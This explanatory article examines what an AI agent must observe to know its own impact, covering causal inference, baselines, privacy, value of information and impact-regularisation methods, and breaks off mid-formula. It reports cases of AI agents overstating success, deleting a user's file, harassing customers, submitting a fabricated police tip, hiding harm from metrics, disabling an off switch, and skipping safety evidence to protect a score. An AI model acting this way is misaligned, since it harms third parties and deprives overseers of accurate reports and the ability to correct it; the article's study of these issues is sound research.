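# How Much an Agent Must Observe to Know Its Own Impact

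## What does it mean for an agent to know its own impact?

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files, sending messages, moving money or giving advice that people follow. Its impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had it acted otherwise. AI safety researchers want agents to consider their impact as well as their task, because an agent can complete its task and still cause harm along the way, including to people who never used it. But considering effects on people seems to require information about them, such as what they earn and whether they pay their rent, so this kind of safety appears to conflict with privacy. The extent of the conflict depends on what there is to know about an impact and how much of that anyone can learn by observation.

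Suppose 1,000,000 households use a budgeting assistant. The company that makes it gives a new version to a randomly chosen half of them and leaves the other half on the old one. During the trial, 1.0% of households with the old version miss a rent payment, compared with 1.1% of those with the new version. With 500,000 households in each group, that is 5,000 households with the old version and 5,500 with the new.

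### Two courses of events

Suppose a household in the new group missed its rent. Knowing the new version's impact on this household requires two facts: whether it misses the rent with the new version, and whether it would have missed the rent with the old one. Let Y1 be the outcome with the action in question and Y0 the outcome without it, where 1 is a missed payment and 0 is a payment on time. The impact on the household is Y1 − Y0, which is 1 if the new version caused the missed payment, −1 if it prevented one, and 0 if it made no difference.

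Statisticians call Y1 and Y0 potential outcomes. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) traces the idea to Jerzy Neyman's work on agricultural field trials in 1923. Only one of the two outcomes ever occurs, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In his example, a fourth grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme, so no researcher can observe the score the same child would have reached after a year on the standard programme. The limit is logical, so better instruments do not remove it. The million households have two million potential outcomes, and even complete surveillance could record only one million of them. Adding people does not help, because, as *From controlled to undisciplined data* (2020) points out, each person adds one observed outcome and one missing one.

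Holland described two ways around the problem. One is to assume that things would have stayed as they were without the action. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the lamp come on feels sure that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, but would not feel sure if the lamp had been flickering all evening. An agent that deletes a file can make a similar assumption, because files seldom vanish by themselves. The assumption is less safe for rent payments, because households miss them for many reasons unrelated to software.

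The other way is to estimate the average impact across many households instead of the impact on one. Because chance alone decided which version each household got, the old group's 1.0% is an estimate of what the new group's rate would have been without the new version. The average impact is about 0.1 percentage points, or about 500 additional households among the 500,000, but the comparison can't show whether the new version changed what any particular household did.

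Both ways rest on assumptions that nobody can fully test. One assumption behind the average is that no household's outcome depends on the version another household received. Suppose a family in the new group runs short and borrows from a neighbour in the old group, who then misses the rent. The assumption fails, and the comparison counts the missed rent against the old version instead of the new one. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) notes that without some such assumption, each of N units has 2^N potential outcomes instead of two.

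### Compared with what

Impact is always relative to some alternative, called the baseline. In the trial, the baseline is the old version. A different baseline can reverse the judgement. If households with no assistant miss the rent more than 1.1% of the time, the new version does harm compared with the old one but good compared with no assistant.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows how the choice of baseline affects an agent that is penalized for changing its surroundings. The paper tests one possible baseline, the world as it was when the agent started, in a small simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. When the customer eats the sushi, the starting state becomes unreachable, and the agent is penalized for a change it didn't cause. The agent learned to take the dish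 off the belt to avoid the penalty.

Comparing the world with one in which the agent had never acted fixes this problem but creates another. Suppose the agent must lift a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Had the agent done nothing, the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent can then lower its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compared each action with doing nothing at that step, and projected the results of both into the future to catch delayed effects. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that doing nothing is not always safe, so this baseline can also mislead. For example, if a budgeting assistant has paid the rent automatically for a year, doing nothing on the first of the month will cause a missed payment.

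The choice of baseline also determines what kind of information an estimate needs. One can record the state of the world at the start, but one has to predict how the world would have gone on without the agent, which requires knowing how people behave when the agent leaves them alone.

Some impacts are a necessary part of the task and not a fault, as when an agent asked to make an omelette breaks eggs. A side effect is an impact that the assigned task did not call for, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. The additional missed rents are also side effects, since the assistant's task was to help with a budget, and they affect people other than its users. An affected person is anyone whose life the agent changes, including an unpaid landlord or a child in the household. An affected person who neither uses the agent nor has agreed to its data practices is usually called a third party.

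### Four things to know about an effect

Knowing its own impact may mean that an agent can see what happened, identify its own part in it, recognise that the result is bad, or say who was affected. An agent can have any one of these abilities without the others.

Whether an agent observes an outcome depends on its sensors and on what its model of the world can represent. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020), a survey of the field, classifies side effects by whether the agent observes them fully, partly or not at all. An assistant with access to a household's only bank account can fully observe a late rent payment. If the family pays some of the rent in cash, the assistant sees only part of the payment. If a grandmother covers a shortfall in the rent from her savings, the assistant sees nothing of what she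 goes without as a result.

Current agents sometimes fail to establish even the immediate results of their actions. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) ran 16 models on everyday tasks in simulated apps and planted hazards in the apps. One hazard was an error message that left unclear whether an action, such as a payment, had gone through, so the agent should check before trying again. When this hazard and three others were present together, the share of runs in which the agent overstated its success rose from 27.4% to 61.4%. The increase can't be attributed to the ambiguous error alone, but it is reason enough not to treat an agent's report of an outcome as evidence that it happened.

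The assistant can see the late payment and still not know what caused it. It may have advised the family to clear a credit card bill first, or a parent may have lost a job that week, and the bank record could look much the same in either case. Even a complete record of what happened would lack the other potential outcome, which is what would have happened if the assistant had acted differently.

Recognising that a result is bad takes a different kind of knowledge. Saisubramanian and colleagues write that an agent may observe the scratch it has made on a wall without knowing that anyone minds. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a software agent that similarly missed the harm it did. It was asked to append one file to another with a script that people could run repeatedly without adding the text twice. The agent met that requirement by emptying the source file, which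 nobody had asked it to touch. The command was in the agent's own script, so more data about the files would hardly have helped. The agent did not understand what the user would want to keep. On 150 such tasks, four leading models did the assigned work correctly 95% of the time, but did it without the harm in question only 37% of the time. These rates do not show how often such harm occurs in ordinary use, because the researchers had picked tasks on which other models had already done the harm.

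Who was affected is a further question. A count of 5,500 missed payments doesn't identify the households behind them, which the company would have to know to offer them help. To compensate only those harmed by the new version, it would also have to know which of the 5,500 would otherwise have paid, and a list of the households wouldn't show this.

An agent can also learn to avoid a harm without knowing all of this. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that when an outside authority provides feedback, the agent may only need to observe the conditions that trigger a side effect. An agent that must identify the harm alone needs much broader knowledge of the world. Suppose the company found that people miss rent after the assistant recommends a large card payment in the last week of the month. It could forbid that advice, and the assistant would then need to know only the date and the size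 of the payment.

### Who does the observing

Often someone other than the agent knows the agent's impact. A model working on a task sees the conversation and the results of its tools, which in the budgeting case cover one household at a time. It cannot measure a rate of 1.1% from a single conversation. The company can compare half a million households with another half million, but the model may never receive the result. An outside auditor sees what the company lets it inspect and anything it gathers independently, for instance by surveying tenants.

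Even a company can observe only part of what an agent does. In many deployments, one firm hosts the model and another builds the agent on top of it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls the result an observability gap. The host can log each input and output, along with the account that paid for it, but it does not see what the agent then does in the world. The person on the receiving end sees the harm but cannot tell which account, or even which host, is behind it. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tasked with reducing cancellations finds that guilt works and escalates to harassment. Neither the customer, who has the messages, nor the host, which has the log, can determine alone which agent acted, and that is a simpler question than whether the agent's action made a difference.

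A case from July 2026 had some of these features. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a fabricated tip to a Philadelphia police page that collected information on unsolved murders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the model had presented itself as someone who might know about the case, and that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them. Detectives and bereaved families are third parties to such a test. Learning of the effect on them did not require watching them, since the model submitted the tip during the company's own test.

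### Two senses of privacy

Privacy can concern who may collect data about a person at all, or what the published results of an analysis reveal about the people in the data. A company that copies every household's bank records and publishes a single percentage may reveal little about any household but still violate privacy by collecting the records. A study of fifty consenting volunteers that prints their answers in detail collects the data properly but reveals too much about them.

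The most influential account of when information may be collected comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argued that gathering and passing on information should fit the setting it comes from and follow that setting's norms. *Privacy*, part of the social research textbook Bit by Bit, gives an example: many patients would not mind their doctor showing their records to another doctor, but would object if the doctor sold them to a marketing firm. The information is the same in both cases, so its sensitivity cannot explain the difference. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) lists five things one must specify before judging a flow of information: whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the condition under which it passes, such as consent.

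This applies to the rent records. A household lets the assistant read its bank account to plan a budget. If the company's safety researchers then read the same records to look for harm, the recipient has changed and the household's consent may not cover the new use. The researchers' good purpose is not enough to make the flow proper, and the norms may be unclear. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues more generally that agents turn one instruction into actions across several services, which makes the relevant setting hard to identify in advance.

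Critics also find the theory too deferential to custom. According to *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025), an account based on existing norms cannot fault a harmful practice once it has become normal. Engelmann and Nissenbaum answer that a norm is legitimate only insofar as it supports the purposes and values of its setting. This meets the objection in principle, but people who disagree about what a budgeting service is for will still disagree about which information flows it permits.

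The theory has more difficulty with inference. Engelmann and Nissenbaum concede that someone may still be able to use a series of proper flows to work out information that should not have reached them. Published figures carry the same danger. A reader learns almost nothing about any one household from the fact that 5,500 of 500,000 missed the rent, but if the figure were broken down by apartment building, neighbours could work out which family had missed it. Differential privacy addresses this danger with a mathematical guarantee that limits how much a published result depends on any one person's data. It does not settle whether anyone should have collected the data.

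### What the trial needs to observe

To find the difference of 0.1 percentage points, the company needs to know which version each household had and whether it missed a payment. The calculation uses only four totals, the size of each group and the number of missed payments in each. A bank feed, a survey or a program on the household's own phone has to record every missed payment, but no analyst has to read a family's spending or learn its name.

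The 500 additional missed payments are a net figure, so the new version may have caused more than 500 households to miss the rent while keeping others from missing it. The totals also do not distinguish a payment two days late from the start of an eviction, and they do not include landlords. Further observation could reveal evictions and effects on landlords, with some loss of privacy for tenants and for people who never chose the assistant. Even then, there would be no way to identify which households would have paid under the old version.

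## Why would an agent that cares about consequences want to watch people?

The trial of the budgeting assistant needs only four totals. But an agent whose objective depended on how each household fares might do better with full bank records, and better still if it also knew about medical bills and family arguments over money. The concern that such an agent would tend towards surveillance rests on three premises:

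1. The agent's objective depends on how people fare.
2. Better information about how people fare leads to better decisions.
3. Much of that information lies in people's private lives.

If all three hold, the objective rewards the agent for observing private lives, even if nobody designed it to spy.

Designers decide whether an agent's objective depends on how people fare. An assistant scored only on whether the budget adds up gains nothing from learning that a tenant faces eviction, and some safety proposals penalize changes in the agent's own abilities instead of effects on people. When people's welfare is the objective, the agent usually has to learn what they want as well as what happens to them. *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (2024) models an agent that never observes its own reward and can learn about it only by querying a human. The agent benefits directly from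 querying because the answers help it get more reward in the long run. A question is less intrusive than a bank feed because the person can decline to answer.

The more finely an agent tailors its decisions to individuals, the more private the information it needs. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (2024) acknowledges that fitting an AI system to one person's values requires deeply private data. An agent needs much less to make a decision that treats everyone alike. If the company must choose one version for a million households, it needs to know the average effect, not why any particular family pays late.

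Better information improves decisions only when it is about certain facts, and decision theorists have a way to tell which ones.

### Which facts are worth observing

The value of information is how much better a decision-maker can expect a decision to turn out if they learn a given fact before deciding. Ronald Howard defined the idea in 1966. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) used it in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* to work out what an AI system would benefit from observing.

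A causal influence diagram shows each variable as a node, with arrows from causes to effects. The agent's decision is a rectangle, its utility (the quantity it tries to maximize) is an octagon, and every other variable is a circle. Dotted arrows lead into the decision from the variables whose values the agent knows when it decides.

In the paper's main example, a system recommends how many calories a person should eat, and its utility is the person's fitness. Fitness depends on the calories and on physical activity, which the system cannot measure. The system has a step count from a fitness tracker, which is a proxy, an easily observed stand-in for what matters. It also has a rough estimate of walking distance, calculated from the step count alone.

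Let X be a fact that the decision does not affect. The agent has an incentive to observe X if the highest expected utility it can reach is greater with a dotted arrow from X to the decision than without one. Everitt and colleagues give a test for whether a diagram allows such an incentive:

1. Mark the decision and every fact the agent already observes, apart from X.
2. Follow the arrows forward from the decision to a utility node.
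3. From there, trace a route backwards, against the arrows. At an unmarked node, the route may turn and go forwards. If it then meets a marked node, it must turn backwards again. It may not pass through a marked node in any other way.
4. If some route reaches X, observing X could improve the decision.

In the fitness example, physical activity is one step back from fitness in the graph, so the system would benefit from observing it. Following the graph forward from physical activity leads to the step count, which is also useful to observe. The estimate of walking distance adds nothing because it is based on the step count, which the system already has. Treating the step count as observed blocks the path between walking distance and fitness.

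Relying on an imperfect proxy can give a system reason to observe more, which matters for privacy. A low step count could mean that the person hardly moved or that the tracker was left in a drawer all day, so a system that relies on the count also benefits from knowing where the tracker was. Everitt and colleagues point out that dirty gym clothes are useful to observe too, because they can reveal exercise that the tracker missed.

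Denying the system access to a fact does not remove its incentive to learn it. The system may infer physical activity from the step count, or find a way to observe it that its designers did not foresee. The system's objective affects which inferences are useful. In another example from the paper, two universities base admissions on each applicant's choice of department. One wants to fill its departments evenly and doesn't need to know an applicant's gender. The other secretly wants to favour one gender, so it may use the choice of department to guess an applicant's gender.

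A fact that passes the test may still not be worth observing. The diagram contains no quantities, and the test assumes a perfectly rational agent and a correct diagram. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proved that for a single decision, no test based on the diagram alone could rule out more facts. One family's income may well pass the test for the company choosing a version, since income affects whether the family pays its rent, but learning it would almost never change which version the company should release.

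### Why repeated decisions create a demand for monitoring

The test does not apply to anything the decision affects. The fitness system can't base its recommendation on the fitness that results from it, because an arrow from that result back to the recommendation would create a loop. Likewise, a decision to release can't depend on the missed rents that follow it.

This month's records of missed payments can help the company when it reconsiders the new version. How households respond to that version affects missed payments both this month and next month, so this month's records give the company evidence about the response and therefore about next month's missed payments.

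Monitoring the results of an action is useful to an agent only if it can still do something afterwards, such as repair the damage. A budgeting assistant gives advice every month and can use each month's results to inform the next month's advice, so it has reason to keep monitoring for as long as it can still learn from the results.

### When further observation is worth nothing

Suppose that before the trial, the company thinks the new version is equally likely to cause 1,000 extra missed payments across the million households or to prevent 2,000, compared with the old version. If it releases the new version without finding out which is true, it can expect to prevent ½ × 2,000 − ½ × 1,000 = 500 missed payments. If it could find out first, it would release the new version only if it prevented missed payments and otherwise keep the old one, so it could expect to prevent ½ × 2,000 + ½ × 0 =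 1,000. The information is therefore worth 500 prevented missed payments.

No real study is worth more than this, because the calculation assumes that the company learns the truth with certainty and at no cost. In practice, chance may distort a trial's result, and the trial may expose half the households to a harmful version.

The value also depends on how sure the company already is. In the table, the two possible outcomes stay the same and only the probability of the bad one changes. The results are measured in the number of missed payments prevented.

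| Probability that the new version does harm | Best expected result without knowing | Expected result of knowing first | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,970 | 1,980 | 10 |
| 50% | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Two thirds | 0 | 667 | 667 |
| 95% | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Information is most valuable when the probability of harm is two thirds, because then releasing the version and holding it back look equally good. If the probability is 1%, the company would release the version anyway, and gathering more information would prevent 10 missed payments on average.

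Resolving uncertainty is valuable only if it could change a decision. Suppose instead that the new version would prevent either 200 or 2,000 missed payments, and the company didn't know which. It would release the version in either case, so finding out first would be worth nothing. An agent therefore has a principled reason to stop observing when nothing it could still learn would change what it does.

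An agent with more options reaches the stopping point later. Suppose that in the good case, the new version prevents 3,000 missed payments among households with steady pay and causes 1,000 among those with irregular pay. A company that could give each group a different version would prevent 3,000 instead of a net 2,000, but someone or something would have to tell the two groups apart. An assistant that tailors its advice to each family has many more options, so many more private facts could affect its choice. Much of the pressure towards surveillance comes from personalisation, and an agent can care about consequences without offering it.

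An agent can also stop observing too early, because it estimates the value of information from its own beliefs. If it has never considered that a grandmother might be covering a family's rent, it will see no reason to find out what she is going without.

An observation can have positive value to an agent and still be unjustified. An agent that counted only missed rent payments would read a million bank records to prevent a single one, if reading them used none of its resources. Designers can prevent this by making the agent count the loss of privacy as a harm. An objective based on people's welfare arguably should include that harm already, since most people would rather not live under surveillance.

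### When an agent gains by hiding harm

Information that takes no resources to gather cannot lower the best result available to an agent that acts alone and has the right objective, because the agent can always ignore it. But designers often have to penalize an agent for harm they can measure, and the agent may then gain by keeping harm out of the measurements.

Suppose the company scores each version by the missed payments that appear in linked bank accounts. Of the 500,000 households that use the new version in the trial, 5,500 miss the rent. If the assistant had led 1,000 of those 5,500 to move their rent to accounts it cannot see, the company would count only 4,500, fewer than the 5,000 under the old version. The new version would look safer, even though 5,500 households had still missed the rent. Similarly, an agent that loses points only for failures it has confirmed could improve its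 score by not checking whether a payment went through.

In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues give a related test for what an agent would benefit from controlling. They first remove the dotted arrows from observations that cannot help the agent. A variable then qualifies if the remaining arrows lead from it to the utility. A record of harm that determines the agent's penalty always qualifies. The designers want the agent to improve the record by preventing missed payments, but falsifying the record or removing entries from it would also raise the agent's score.

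An agent may even have reason to hide information from people whose goals it fully shares. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies a mathematical model in which a human and an AI assistant receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it, and each may see only part of the world. The assistant counts as interfering with the human's observations if it chooses an action that gives the human less information than another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward.

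The assistant often does best by being open. In one of the paper's examples, it installs software the human needs for an experiment. The installation works half the time, and the computer keeps no log by default. The experiment earns 1 if the software works and loses 2 if it does not, so without a log the human should give up and earn nothing. With a log, the human can see whether the installation worked and run the experiment only if it did, which earns 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore switches logging on. Emmons and colleagues cite earlier research which found that training an assistant on human ratings can instead reward it for hiding error messages.

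Emmons and colleagues proved that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere to reach the best joint result if the human also plays optimally. They found three situations in which interference can help.

An assistant may know something it cannot tell the human directly. In the paper's example, a human is choosing from a list of software versions, and only the assistant knows which ones will work with the rest of the system. The assistant removes the incompatible versions, which guides the human to a good choice. If the human knows that the assistant filters the list this way, the shortened list is more informative than the full one. The assistant doesn't need to filter if it can tell the human what it knows, although Emmons and colleagues caution that real communication takes effort and can fail.

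An assistant may also disguise an option to find out what someone prefers. Suppose a person is choosing between two similar computers, and the assistant makes one appear to be a different type. The person's choice then reveals a preference that will help the assistant with later decisions. The assistant doesn't need this trick if it and the person can talk freely, or if the person is willing to make a worse immediate choice to signal the preference.

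The third reason is human error. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model in which people choose the better option more reliably when the difference in value is larger. In their example, one of two settings for a command is worth 0, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary only identifies the better setting, so its readers expect that setting to be worth 4 on average. At one level of human reliability, readers of the summary get an average value of about 3.93 and readers of the manual about 3.86, because the manual's readers make more mistakes when the difference is only 1.

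A budgeting assistant that hides unaffordable loans from a family would be interfering in this sense, though it might serve the family well. An auditor who saw only the shortened list could not tell whether the assistant had removed bad loans or a competitor's cheaper ones. The auditor would need to inspect the assistant's filtering rule, and could do so without any information about the family.

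### People who avoid knowing their effects

The people who build and oversee agents may also prefer not to know about harm. Much of the evidence that people avoid such knowledge comes from variations on an experiment that the economists Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Xi Jason Kuang published in 2007. One participant chose between option A, which gave the chooser $6 and a stranger $1, and option B, which gave each of them $5. When choosers could see what both people would receive, 74% took the fair option.

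In another version, choosers saw their own payments but not the stranger's. A coin toss had decided whether option A would give the stranger $1 and option B $5, or the reverse. Choosers could click to find out for free. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44% of them did not look. When the two people's interests conflicted, only 37% took the fair option. Dana and colleagues used the term "moral wiggle room" for the room for selfishness that uncertainty creates.

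Some people may not have clicked because it took effort or because they just accepted the screen in front of them. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, therefore had students open one of two paper folders, so that looking and not looking took equal effort, and not even the experimenters knew who had chosen what. The share of choosers who chose fairly fell from 78% to 22% when they could remain ignorant, and 53% did so. The study had only 54 participants, about half of them choosers. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, later combined results from 6,531 participants and also found this tendency, with 40% avoiding easily available information about their effects on others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when they received it.

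People also avoid information for reasons other than wanting an excuse. Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, repeated the experiment with a control group whose choices affected two other people but not themselves. These participants had no selfish choice to excuse, yet many still did not look. Exley and Kessler compared the groups and estimated that concern about appearing selfish, even to oneself, explained at most 19% to 34% of the avoidance. Inattention, laziness and confusion may explain much of the rest. Grossman and Hua report that the share who remained ignorant ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 studies, and that in one experiment it fell sharply when participants saw the information by default. A company that wants its staff to know about harm might therefore achieve a lot by showing them the figures by default.

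AI models also look less often when looking has a downside for them. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) gave four models 900 scenarios in which they could launch a product immediately or first inspect evidence about its safety. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. When a named safety report was available, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96.3% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72.3%, GPT-5.5 in 68.4% and o3 in 48.3%.

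The models' inspection rates did not closely follow the value of information. If every problem led to a failed launch, inspecting would be worth 15 points when the chance of a problem was 10%, and 105 points when it was 70%. Yet that increase in probability raised inspection rates by at most 21 percentage points. The severity of the possible problem mattered much more. o3's inspection rate rose from 15% for negligible problems to 89% for the most serious.

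Tafveez also tested whether models avoided evidence because knowing would oblige them to act. In a separate set of 50 scenarios, all four models always looked at the evidence when looking carried no penalty and created no duties. Deducting 60 points for looking cut the rate to 72% for Opus 4.8 and to between 18% and 33% for the others. When looking carried no points penalty but created a duty to fix any problem, with a possible delay or cancellation, o3's rate fell to 40%. With the duty but no threat of cancellation, it was 86%. This suggests that the models were mostly protecting their score and only occasionally avoiding responsibility. They never gave wilful ignorance as a reason, but such explanations can omit what drove a decision. The scenarios also told the models that evidence might be available, so they did not test whether an agent would notice on its own that it needed to look.

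## What do existing impact measures need to observe?

An impact measure is a formula that scores how much an action changes the world. Designers subtract the score from the agent's reward, so that the agent has a reason to complete its task without changing more than it must. Most proposals take this form:

total reward = task reward − β × d(s, s′)

Here s is the state of the world after the action, s′ is the baseline state, d is the difference between them, and β is the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, an agent walks around a vase because the detour loses little reward, but it still breaks eggs for an omelette because it earns no reward otherwise.

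The difference d can't just add up physical changes. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, describes an agent that works out that its actions will shift the planets' orbits slightly over a billion years. If d measured the mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial by comparison. The formula has to pick out changes that matter to people, and the main proposals differ in how much an agent must know about people to do this.

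### Counting the states an agent can still reach

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in their 2018 paper on baselines, penalizes an agent for closing off possibilities. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γ^N that the agent can achieve

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount of at most 1. If γ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, a state twenty steps away has about 0.82, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all |S| possible states x:

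d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Krakovna and colleagues tested the measure in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. A slightly longer path pushes it to the right, and the agent can later push it back. Even then, the agent ends up on the other side of the box, so neither push is exactly reversible. A simpler measure that considers only whether the agent can return to the baseline state gives both pushes the maximum penalty, so the agent takes the shortest path. Relative reachability gives the push into the corner a larger penalty, because it makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, so the agent takes the longer path.

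To calculate this penalty exactly, the agent needs the complete current state, a list of all possible states, how easily it can get from each state to every other, and a prediction of what would happen if it did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect simulator for the prediction, and they acknowledge that the exact calculation is not feasible beyond gridworlds. If each of twenty households has either paid or missed the rent, there are 2^20 possible states, about a million, and about a trillion ordered pairs of states.

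The formula does not include people's preferences, so losing a trivial state counts as much as losing an important one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states differently, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback, but that would require information about those preferences.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation, which penalizes changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward the agent could expect on goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty is

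penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent divides this penalty by the total it could attain after doing nothing, Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅), and multiplies the result by a weight λ. Suppose two goals are worth 10 and 6 after doing nothing, and 7 and 8 after some action. The penalty is 3 + 2 = 5, or about 0.31 after dividing by 16.

The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. If it counted only losses, an agent facing shutdown could disable its off switch without being penalized, because staying on improves its prospects on every goal.

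The other goals can be random. Turner and colleagues gave each state a random score between 0 and 1 for each goal, so the goals contained no information about what people want. They reasoned that damage which hinders one goal tends to hinder many others. For example, spilled paint interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor. They used 30 random goals by default, but five were enough.

The agent still has to observe people as part of its surroundings. In one of the gridworlds, a person paces back and forth and disappears from the grid if the agent bumps into them. The random goals score whole states, including the person's position, so removing the person changes what the agent can attain. If the state omitted the person's position, the collision would not affect the penalty in this way.

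The version of the agent that learned without a world model also failed a test of whether it would leave its off switch alone. The agent would be shut down unless it disabled the switch within the first two steps. At the first step, the penalty compared disabling the switch with doing nothing for one step. The agent could still disable the switch at the second step, so the two options looked almost equally good for its other goals, and the penalty was small. To catch delayed effects, an agent needs a model that can predict several steps ahead.

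### One random goal in SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested the method in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid come to life or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread. A SafeLife world has billions of possible states, compared with dozens in the earlier gridworlds. The agent saw a 25 × 25 window of squares around itself. It earned reward for maintaining grey cells in marked areas or for removing red cells, and the task reward did not penalise it for destroying green ones.

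The penalty used only one other goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number. The other goal was to make that number large. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal, and then 3.9 million steps learning its task with the penalty.

Turner and colleagues compared it with an agent trained on the same task without a penalty, using PPO, a standard training algorithm. They scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with how those cells would have developed without the agent. For each task they generated sets of eight worlds, usually four sets, and averaged the results over five training runs per set.

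| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without the penalty | Task reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain grey cells, fewer green cells nearby | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Maintain grey cells, more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Maintain grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

Not every random goal works well. When the researchers replaced the neural network's number with a random combination of what the agent saw, side effects fell by 48% in the task with yellow cells but only slightly in the others. A cruder penalty for changing any cell from its starting state prevented more side effects in two of the tasks, although the agent usually earned nothing when yellow cells appeared at random. The researchers tested the agents in the same worlds they had trained in.

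The agent reduced damage to the green cells without being told that they mattered. To measure this reduction, the researchers had to know which cells mattered and simulate each world without the agent. A company could likewise use a penalty that required no rent data and still need that data to find out whether the penalty worked.

### Preparing for a future task

A third proposal starts from the idea that side effects matter because someone may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. A broken vase, for instance, rules out any future task of putting flowers in it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, therefore added a reward for remaining able to complete possible future tasks:

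added reward = β × D(s) × Σ F(i) × Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and Vᵢ(s) is how well the agent could do that task from state s. D(s) is 1 if the current task is over and otherwise 1 − γ, which represents the chance that the task ends at that step. In the experiments, every possible state was equally likely to be the next goal.

This reward alone gives an agent a reason to interfere with people. In the sushi restaurant described earlier, the agent took the sushi off the belt because a customer eating it would make every future task involving it impossible. Adding an imaginary agent that has done nothing since the start fixes this. The real agent gets credit for a future task only to the extent that both agents could complete it, so it gains nothing by saving the sushi. In a world without randomness, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

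The corrected agent avoided both interference and side effects in every gridworld where exact calculation was possible. In a puzzle with three boxes and three coins, the exact method ran out of memory. An agent using a neural-network approximation caused an average of 1.04 side effects per attempt there, compared with 3 for an agent with no added reward.

Starting the baseline at the beginning of the task helps with some delayed harms. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. A measure that compares each action with doing nothing at that step penalizes the agent for opening the door but then gives it no further reason to close it, because the vase also breaks in that baseline. If the baseline is never having left the house, the vase stays intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

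But this baseline requires a prediction that covers the agent's entire period of operation, such as how a family would have managed a whole year without its budgeting assistant.

### What these measures miss in the rent case

Suppose the assistant advises a family to pay off a credit card, and the family then can't pay the rent. If the assistant's model of the world covers only its own tools and conversations, almost nothing in that model changes. The assistant can still read the account, draw up a budget and send messages, so all three measures give a penalty close to zero.

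If the model also includes whether the rent arrived on time, missing the deadline makes every state with an on-time payment unreachable, and relative reachability registers a loss. But missing the deadline to enter a prize draw could register a similar loss. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* illustrates the problem of ignoring how much an effect matters, using the example of a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The controller may choose a process that releases a small amount of toxic waste over one that releases a larger amount of harmless waste.

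A capable agent can also do great harm while remaining able to do whatever it could do before. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent may get around limits on its own power by creating another agent or persuading a person to act for it. This matters for a budgeting assistant because most of its effects come from people following its advice.

### Considering other people's prospects

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, based their measure on how well others can do after the agent has finished. At the end of its task, the agent receives

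α₁ × r₁ + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

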